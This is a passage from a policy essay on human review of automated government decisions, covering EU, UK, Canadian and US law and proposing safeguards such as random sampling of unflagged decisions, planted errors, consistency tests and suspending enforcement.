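The Court did not say how heavily someone must rely on a score before the rule applies. The Wisconsin trial showed that agreement with a score is a poor measure of reliance on it. To show that its reviewers really decide, an agency would need evidence of what they do when the software is wrong.

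Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In February 2025 the Court interpreted this right in a case where a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company used their data to reach the result, and that a complex formula isn't enough. It might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the outcome. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

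Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people significantly affected by decisions based on most high-risk systems, even if a person made the final decision. The agency must explain the software's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither right clearly covers an exempt machine check, so the warehouse worker might never learn that a flag had led someone to reconsider her claim.

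The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act and two regulations on aviation and machinery, but not the GDPR. A separate Commission proposal from November 2025 would reword Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also clarify that a company can rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision. Neither change would make much difference to a benefit agency that relies on legislation.

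EU law gives people an explicit right to review on request in some consumer disputes. Under 2025 amendments described by the European Commission, out-of-court dispute bodies must tell the parties when they use automated means in their decisions and let them ask for a human to review the outcome. The rule covers simple software as well as AI.

### Britain and Canada

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations specifying what kinds of involvement count as meaningful, which could tighten or weaken the test.

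The forms of human review described earlier differ in whether they meaningfully involve a person "in the taking of the decision". A reviewer who approves every refusal before it takes effect may meet this test, though this is doubtful if the reviewer has four minutes and a summary to work from. Sampling and review on request come too late, because the software has already decided. When software checks an examiner's decision, the examiner's judgment should easily meet the test.

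Failing the test has milder consequences under British law than under EU law. For most kinds of data, a British authority can let software make significant decisions as long as the authority tells people, lets them make representations, and gives them a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result. In effect, Parliament has accepted review on request as the normal protection. The old restrictions largely remain for sensitive data, so automating the decision on a disability claim would still require explicit consent or a specific legal basis. A fraud case like those in Michigan could rest on wage records alone and would then get only the lighter protection. Michigan's experience suggests that this protection would be inadequate if people don't read or understand the notice.

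Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds most federal departments but not the courts, and its requirements depend mainly on how much harm a decision can do. It covers software that assists officials as well as software that replaces them, so it could also apply to software that checks human decisions. A department answers a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. Software may decide without a person at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse. The department must also offer people a way to challenge decisions.

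This seems a better way to allocate human attention than one rule for every decision, since people need more protection against losing a pension than against a delayed fishing licence. But departments score their own systems, and the rule for the higher levels requires a human decision without setting a minimum standard of accuracy.

Canadian courts have sometimes found it sufficient that a human formally made the decision. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), the Federal Court rejected a challenge to a work permit refusal that involved software, noting that an officer had made the decision. The court reviewed whether the decision was reasonable on the record. This kind of review can identify a bad decision in one file, but it would not reveal that software had led hundreds of officers to make the same mistake.

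### Due process in the United States

The United States has no general law like the GDPR or the AI Act, so the main limit on both designs is the constitutional guarantee of due process. The leading case, *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), concerns disability benefits. The SSA had stopped George Eldridge's payments, and he argued that it should have held a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed his interest in the payments against the government's interest, including the cost of more procedure. It also considered the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure and how much an additional safeguard would probably reduce that risk.

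Eldridge lost. Claimants could already see their files and respond in writing before payments stopped, and could have a full hearing afterwards, with back pay if they won. The Court thought doctors' reports could usually settle the medical question without live testimony. It also noted that disability insurance, unlike welfare, does not depend on financial need.

The parties in *Mathews* disagreed about the error rate because 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions were reversed, but only 3.3% of all reconsideration decisions were. The Court said that bare statistics rarely measure fairness well, especially when claimants can submit new evidence on appeal.

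Under the *Mathews* balancing test, a machine check counts as an additional safeguard. In the earlier model of 100,000 cases, the check removed 4,575 errors with 10,500 reviews. At the SSA's price of about $170 a review, each error removed costs roughly $390, plus the cost of the software. A successful claim is worth around $270,000, so on these figures the balance strongly favours the check. But courts normally use *Mathews* to decide what notice and hearings are required, and ordering an agency to adopt software would go much further. A claimant would also need evidence that the software works, and the SSA never measured whether Insight reduced remands.

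When software makes the first decision, the additional safeguard is a human reviewer. The case for human review is strongest before an agency cuts off a benefit that someone needs to live on, and when the decision depends on intent or credibility. It is weaker when complete records can settle the claim. The Supreme Court has not decided whether first-time applicants have the same protection as people already receiving benefits, though many lower courts have given it to them.

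In *Mathews*, the Court said that procedures should reflect the risk of error in the generality of cases, not in rare exceptions. This is a particular weakness for software, because a program that is right for 95% of people and always wrong for those with irregular earnings could look acceptable. Claimants would do better to challenge the rule itself, or to define the relevant cases as those of people with irregular earnings.

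Courts have nevertheless recognised due process claims over automated systems. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court let claims over MiDAS proceed because the plaintiffs plausibly alleged that the agency had taken their property without adequate notice or a chance to be heard. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state for such violations. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court found that Idaho had violated due process by setting disabled people's care budgets with an unreliable formula.

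A White House memorandum of April 2025 adds rules for federal agencies on "high-impact" AI, including testing, human oversight and a way to appeal. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Software that decides benefit claims would qualify, but a check like Insight probably would not, as long as staff treat its flags as a reason to look again.

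The best-known decision in criminal cases is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, and a Wisconsin judge sentenced him to six years in prison. The judge had seen a report from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, that rated Loomis high risk. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company kept its method secret, and that the score was based on the behaviour of a group.

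Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges may not treat a score as the determining factor, and must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of it. Reports containing scores must also warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups, and that some studies have raised concerns about how the tool classifies minority offenders. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

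The protection in *Loomis* depends on the judge being able to set the score aside. A judge can learn from a warning that the score may be wrong, but not whether it is wrong about the defendant in court. Independent reasons don't prove that the score had no effect either, because a judge who has already seen it can usually find other facts to support the same sentence. Running a machine check after the judge has chosen a sentence and written the reasons would largely avoid this problem, but if the judge then raised the sentence because of a flag, the defendant could fairly ask to see the flag.

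## Procedural safeguards for each design

European and British laws on human review don't specify how many minutes a reviewer needs or how to tell whether the reviewer is paying attention. The *ADM impact assessment* (2026) from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Agencies therefore need working procedures, each aimed at a particular failure. Researchers have tested a few of these in experiments, but the case for the others rests mostly on what went wrong without them.

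### Flagging grants as well as refusals

A machine check that looks only at grants will never find a wrongful refusal, and officials will learn that only their grants draw scrutiny. To prevent this, an agency can keep separate lists of flagged grants and flagged refusals, and reserve reviewers' time for each. The agency should also judge the check by the errors it corrects rather than the money it saves.

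Someone who has won a benefit needs extra protection, since a flag could lead the agency to take it away. The agency should tell her about the supposed error and let her respond before it changes the decision. ACUS, a US federal body that advises agencies on procedure, suggests in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021) that agencies review cases before decisions take effect or while an appeal is still possible. It also warns that these reviews must not interfere with adjudicators' independence. The argument for two lists is based on the SSA's long experience of checking mostly grants, not on a trial.

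### Estimating the errors that no flag caught

To learn how many errors its software misses, an agency has to read a random sample of unflagged decisions. In an invented example, a benefit agency makes 40,000 decisions a year. Its software flags 4,000, and reviewers find that 2,000 of these are wrong. To estimate the errors among the other 36,000, the agency first chooses a sample size:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²,

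where p is a guess at the share of decisions that are wrong, E is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. With a guess of 5% and a margin of 1.5 percentage points, n is about 811. The agency settles on 800 and takes half from grants and half from refusals, so that it learns enough about each.

| Unflagged decisions | Number | Sampled | Found wrong | Estimated missed errors |
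|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 24,000 | 400 | 14 (3.5%) | 840 |
| Refusals | 12,000 | 400 | 32 (8%) | 960 |
| Total | 36,000 | 800 | 46 | 1,800 |

The agency has to scale up each row separately. If it applied the overall rate of 46 in 800 to all 36,000 decisions, it would get 2,070 errors, which is too high because refusals make up half the sample but only a third of the decisions. The margin of error for the total is

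1.96 × √(Σ w²p(1 − p)/n),

where w is each row's share of the unflagged decisions, and p and n are that row's error rate and sample size. This gives 1.5 percentage points, or about 540 decisions, so the software probably missed between 1,260 and 2,340 errors. It caught 2,000 of an estimated 3,800, or 53%, with a plausible range of 46% to 61%.

At the SSA's cost of about $170 a review, the sample would cost $136,000, a fifth of what the agency spends reading flagged decisions. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many files. ACUS acknowledges that random sampling can waste reviewers' time on sound decisions, but notes that targeted selection may miss problems nobody has thought of. It recommends using more than one method.

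The margin of error covers only the chance variation from sampling. If reviewers also mistake 2% of correct decisions for wrong ones, nearly two of the five percentage points in the estimate come from reviewers' mistakes. Two people should therefore read each file independently, and the agency should mix in some flagged files so that reviewers can't guess whether a file was flagged.

### Groups and changes in the law

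An overall catch rate of 53% can conceal a much lower rate for one group, a concern the Recon Approach raises. Counting each group's flags won't reveal the lower rate, because a group with few flags may have few errors. The agency has to estimate the share of errors caught in each group, which requires a random sample from each. If only 100 people in the sample filed their claims in Spanish, the margin of error for an error rate of 5% among them is more than four points. To get the 1.5-point margin for each of five language groups, the agency would need about 4,000 files in total.

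Software can also keep applying a law after it has changed. Bell and colleagues report that California's parole board adopted five packages of new regulations between 2015 and 2020. The legislature also changed hearings for prisoners who were under 26 at the time of the crime and for those over 60. An outlier model trained on older decisions would flag the first commissioners who applied the new law correctly. If a change affects 5% of the board's 6,000 annual hearings, the model will have only 300 new decisions to learn from after a year.

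A rule check is simpler to update than an outlier model when the law changes. Each test should list its legal source and a date, so that staff can switch it off when that law changes. They should then rerun cases with known answers before switching it back on. An outlier model may have to stay off for the affected cases until enough new decisions exist.

Such software needs continual maintenance, and agencies often fail to budget for it. Glaze and colleagues compare this upkeep to the continuous training of human staff. The SSA had spent over $3.4 million on Insight by the time of the 2019 audit, but its Office of the Inspector General noted that the agency had not estimated maintenance costs.

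### Keeping flags out of discipline

Staff may change sound drafts to avoid flags if they expect the flags to count against them. ACUS recommends that agencies not use quality reviews in ways that could improperly influence decisions or personnel matters, and US law forbids agencies to rate the job performance of administrative law judges. An agency could show a decision's flags to the person who wrote it and give managers only the totals for the office. ACUS still wants staff to receive individual feedback, both positive and negative, so the aim is to let them learn from flags without being punished for them.

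This safeguard takes away one way for managers to find people who do poor work. They would have to rely on complaints, reversals and ordinary supervision, which are slower. An agency could make an exception for evidence of misconduct, as long as it defines misconduct beforehand and doesn't count disagreement with the software as misconduct. The main evidence for this safeguard is Luo's account of the pressure on Chinese judges.

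### Should the claimant see the flag?

Suppose the judge dismissed the flag about the warehouse worker's hands and denied her claim. If the worker could see the flag, she could take the two conflicting passages to the Appeals Council. This would help most if she had no lawyer, because she would be unlikely to find the contradiction herself. Disclosure would also give officials a reason to answer flags properly and let outsiders find out whether the software works well.

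However, many flags are false, so disclosing them could encourage many hopeless appeals. Judges might write defensively, and an agency afraid of litigation might raise its threshold for flagging decisions or abandon the software. ACUS says that quality assurance systems are not avenues for "collateral attack", meaning a challenge to an individual decision outside the normal appeal. In a dispute between two private parties, a flag that helps the loser also means the winner must defend the result again.

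Most of these objections concern treating the flag as a ground of appeal. If the claimant can read the flag but not appeal on that ground, she still has to show that the decision contains an error. A sensible rule would be to disclose a flag before it leads to any change against her, and to release unresolved flags with the official's short reply on request once the decision is issued. Her appeal would then be about the contradiction in the decision rather than the flag.

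An outlier score is harder to deal with, because it suggests that the official's colleagues would have allowed the claim but doesn't identify a mistake. It would help the claimant only where the law treats inconsistency as a reason to reconsider. To measure how disclosure affects the number of appeals, an agency could disclose flags in a random half of its cases and compare how many people appeal and how many win.

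### A first view without the machine

When people review automated decisions, an agency can guard against automation bias by hiding the software's answer until the reviewer has recorded a view. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested this with 150 people in Spain, not chosen for legal expertise, who judged three mock criminal cases from witness testimony. A supposed AI system gave good advice in two cases and bad advice in the third. In the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the advice were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first.

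Most of that advantage disappeared when the people who had judged first then saw the advice and had to confirm or change their answer. After doing so, 43.2% of them were right, compared with 34.2% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Few people accepted the bad advice outright. Nearly half of all participants chose a "medium" probability of guilt, an option that an official deciding a benefit claim doesn't have.

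How confident reviewers are in their first view also matters. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which 27 people first recorded their own answers. When the AI's answer differed, they switched to it in 81.8% of the trials where they had been least confident and 35.9% of those where they had been most confident. Recording a first view is therefore not enough, so the agency could let that view stand unless the reviewer writes down what in the file changed their mind. It could also send disagreements to a second reviewer who doesn't know which answer came from the software. Neither experiment tested these rules.

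Hiding the software's answer from reviewers also withholds good advice. In the mock trials, 63.2% of people who saw the good advice first got both of those cases right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged without it. Because the procedure would also cancel most of the savings from automation, an agency might use it for only one case in twenty, chosen at random. The agency could still measure how often its reviewers and software disagree.

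The SSA once took a similar precaution. Glaze and colleagues describe a model that predicted which claims awaiting a hearing would succeed, so that the agency could take the most likely successes first. The agency didn't show adjudicators the predictions, to avoid prejudicing them. This was wise, because the model marked about 10% of cases as likely allowances when the usual rate was at most 3%.

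### Planted errors and unaided practice

People tend to miss rare things. If software is wrong in 2% of cases, a reviewer sees 49 right answers for every wrong one and may stop looking for errors. Airport screeners have the same problem because bombs are rare in luggage. As *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains, many airports project pictures of weapons onto X-ray images of real luggage, which gives screeners practice and feedback and lets managers measure their performance. A benefit agency could put files with known errors into the review queue and remove them after review, so that no claimant receives a planted decision.

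Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. Planting extra targets and giving feedback on them helped the students find more of the real ones, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. But in a later experiment with two kinds of target, people improved mainly at finding the kind the researchers planted more often. An agency that plants only decisions with missing findings may do little to help its reviewers notice badly weighed medical evidence.

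The students saw one planted target for every five ordinary displays. Planting errors at that ratio would add 20% to a reviewer's work. Legal errors are also much less clear-cut than a letter T. Reviewers who expect more errors might start overturning correct decisions, so the agency should plant some difficult but correct decisions as well.

Reviewers can also lose the skill they need. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of doctors who began using AI in some colonoscopies. In the colonoscopies they performed without it, the share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' effort may have changed too. The paper's theoretical model suggests that better software could make the problem worse. In its illustration, an organisation with a very good automated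 checker stops funding practice for its staff. When the checker first fails, they catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at an organisation with a weaker checker.

Some regulators therefore require practice. US reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to keep an active licence. Benefit reviewers could decide a few cases a month without software, and cases they decide before seeing the software's answer would count towards this total.

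### Time, authority and reasons

To set a minimum time for each review, the agency can measure how long competent people take to decide a sample of files without pressure. If they take 20 minutes per file, the agency in the earlier example, with 10,000 decisions a month, would need about 24 reviewers instead of five to approve every decision. If it can't afford them, it should review fewer decisions and give each one the full time. A minimum time guarantees only that the file was open, so the planted errors are still necessary.

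Reviewers have authority when disagreeing with the system is no harder than agreeing with it, unlike in the system that consultants proposed to Michigan. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers give written reasons whether they agree or disagree, and that a sample of agreements be audited to detect rubber-stamping. According to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, draft guidance from the British regulator says reviewers should also understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. These conditions are necessary but, as the bail studies showed, don't guarantee good decisions.

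The affected person also needs reasons she can use to challenge the decision. A Robodebt letter could have said: "Your employer reported $26,000 for the year. We assumed that you earned $1,000 every fortnight. If you did not, your debt may be wrong." It should also have offered to get the pay records from the employer. Such a letter is easy to produce when the software follows simple rules, but harder when it uses a complex model. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review in the UK, suggests that the duty to explain may discourage organisations from automating. An agency can test two versions of a letter on random groups to see which one leads more people with wrong decisions to object.

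### Suspending enforcement

An agency should not collect a debt or penalty until the review ends, because winning an appeal is little use to someone who has already lost her home. The pause should last until a person has examined the evidence, whether or not the debtor has objected. A pause that started only after an objection would not have helped the people in Michigan whose notices went to online accounts they weren't using.

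An agency that suspends collection of 10,000 debts, averaging $2,000 each, for three months loses about $200,000 at an interest rate of 4% a year, plus whatever it can no longer collect from people who move or go bankrupt. If one debt in five is wrong, the pause also stops the agency from taking $4 million from 2,000 people who owe nothing. Some people will ask for a review just to gain time, which is a reason to finish reviews quickly. The case for suspension is based on what happened in Michigan and Australia, not on a comparison of agencies with and without it.

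A refused applicant has no existing payment for the agency to protect. The agency could pay her provisionally while it reviews the refusal, but she would have to repay the money if she lost, unless the agency agreed to bear the cost.

### Reopening similar cases

To correct a faulty software rule for everyone it affected, an agency needs a trigger for searching past decisions, such as three reversals for the same reason in a month. When the trigger is met, the agency should stop using the rule, find every decision it affected, and rerun those cases with the corrected software. People can examine the cases in which the result changes. The agency should write to everyone affected, including those who never appealed or missed the deadline.

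Examining 40,000 decisions at $170 each would cost $6.8 million, before refunds. Michigan's review of unappealed fraud findings is the best evidence that such a search is worthwhile. A search may also reveal people whom the faulty rule overpaid. Demanding the money back would make them pay for the agency's mistake, so the agency could instead correct only their future benefits.

People can cause repeated errors too. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, recommends a process for re-reviewing decisions after an organisation discovers "one rogue human reviewer". Likewise, if a machine check wrongly flags drafts, the agency should reopen those that staff changed as a result.

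### Changing a detail that should not matter

Consistency tests can find errors without anyone knowing the right answer. The tester changes something legally irrelevant, such as the claimant's name or the wording of a medical report, and runs the software again. If the result changes, at least one answer is wrong. In a related test, the tester makes a case stronger and checks that the result doesn't get worse. For example, the warehouse worker should not lose her claim because her file now also documents a hand injury. The tests work equally well on software that flags human decisions, since rewording a draft should not remove a flag.

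Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, to make bail decisions about 1,560 suspects. They then altered each suspect's criminal record. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. They also tested a smaller model that predicted whether a court would find a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the fact to which the model gave most weight reversed half of its predictions of no violation. Testers should therefore look for the details most likely to produce inconsistent decisions instead of changing details at random.

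These tests take little work, though a lawyer has to confirm that each change is irrelevant. Passing them proves little, as Fluri and colleagues acknowledge. Robodebt's formula would have passed, because it averaged income the same way whatever a person's name was. Testing people is harder. An examiner may remember the first version of a file, and if a colleague gets the second version, any difference in their decisions could come from the change or from the examiners themselves.

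### Logs, published rates and outside evaluators

Nearly all of these safeguards depend on records. For each case, ACUS recommends recording who worked on it, what the issues were, how the agency resolved them and what happened on appeal. Both designs also need a record of the software's version, the data it used, what it displayed and when, and what the person did next. The system should collect this automatically. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General, the SSA's appeals office stopped tracking Insight's performance after five months because staff had to update the reports by hand. Detailed logs also make it easier to monitor staff, so the limits on discipline should cover the logs too.

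Publishing how often reviewers override the software and how often appeals succeed would let outsiders spot when review is only a formality. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about reviewing software, proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. It argues that someone who never overrides a machine that makes mistakes is not reviewing. That is too harsh when the reviewer has seen few cases. If the software is wrong in 2% of cases, a reviewer has about a 36% chance of seeing no errors in 50 cases.

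*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that officials in Catalonia disagree with RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, in only 3.2% of cases. Only 18% of the prisoners it rates high risk go on to reoffend. These figures suggest excessive deference but don't prove it, because a group can be much riskier than average even if most of its members never reoffend. Published rates should be a reason to examine actual cases. If an agency turns them into targets, reviewers may override decisions just to meet them.

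An agency that evaluates its own system has an incentive to report good results. ACUS recommends that the people who check quality be free from pressure by those whose work they review. An internal unit can meet this standard when it checks individual decisions, but someone whose budget and career don't depend on the agency, such as an inspector general, needs to judge whether the whole system works and whether it is lawful. Evaluators need to draw their own random samples. They also need to obtain internal documents, including legal advice, so that officials can't mislead them as they misled the Ombudsman over Robodebt.
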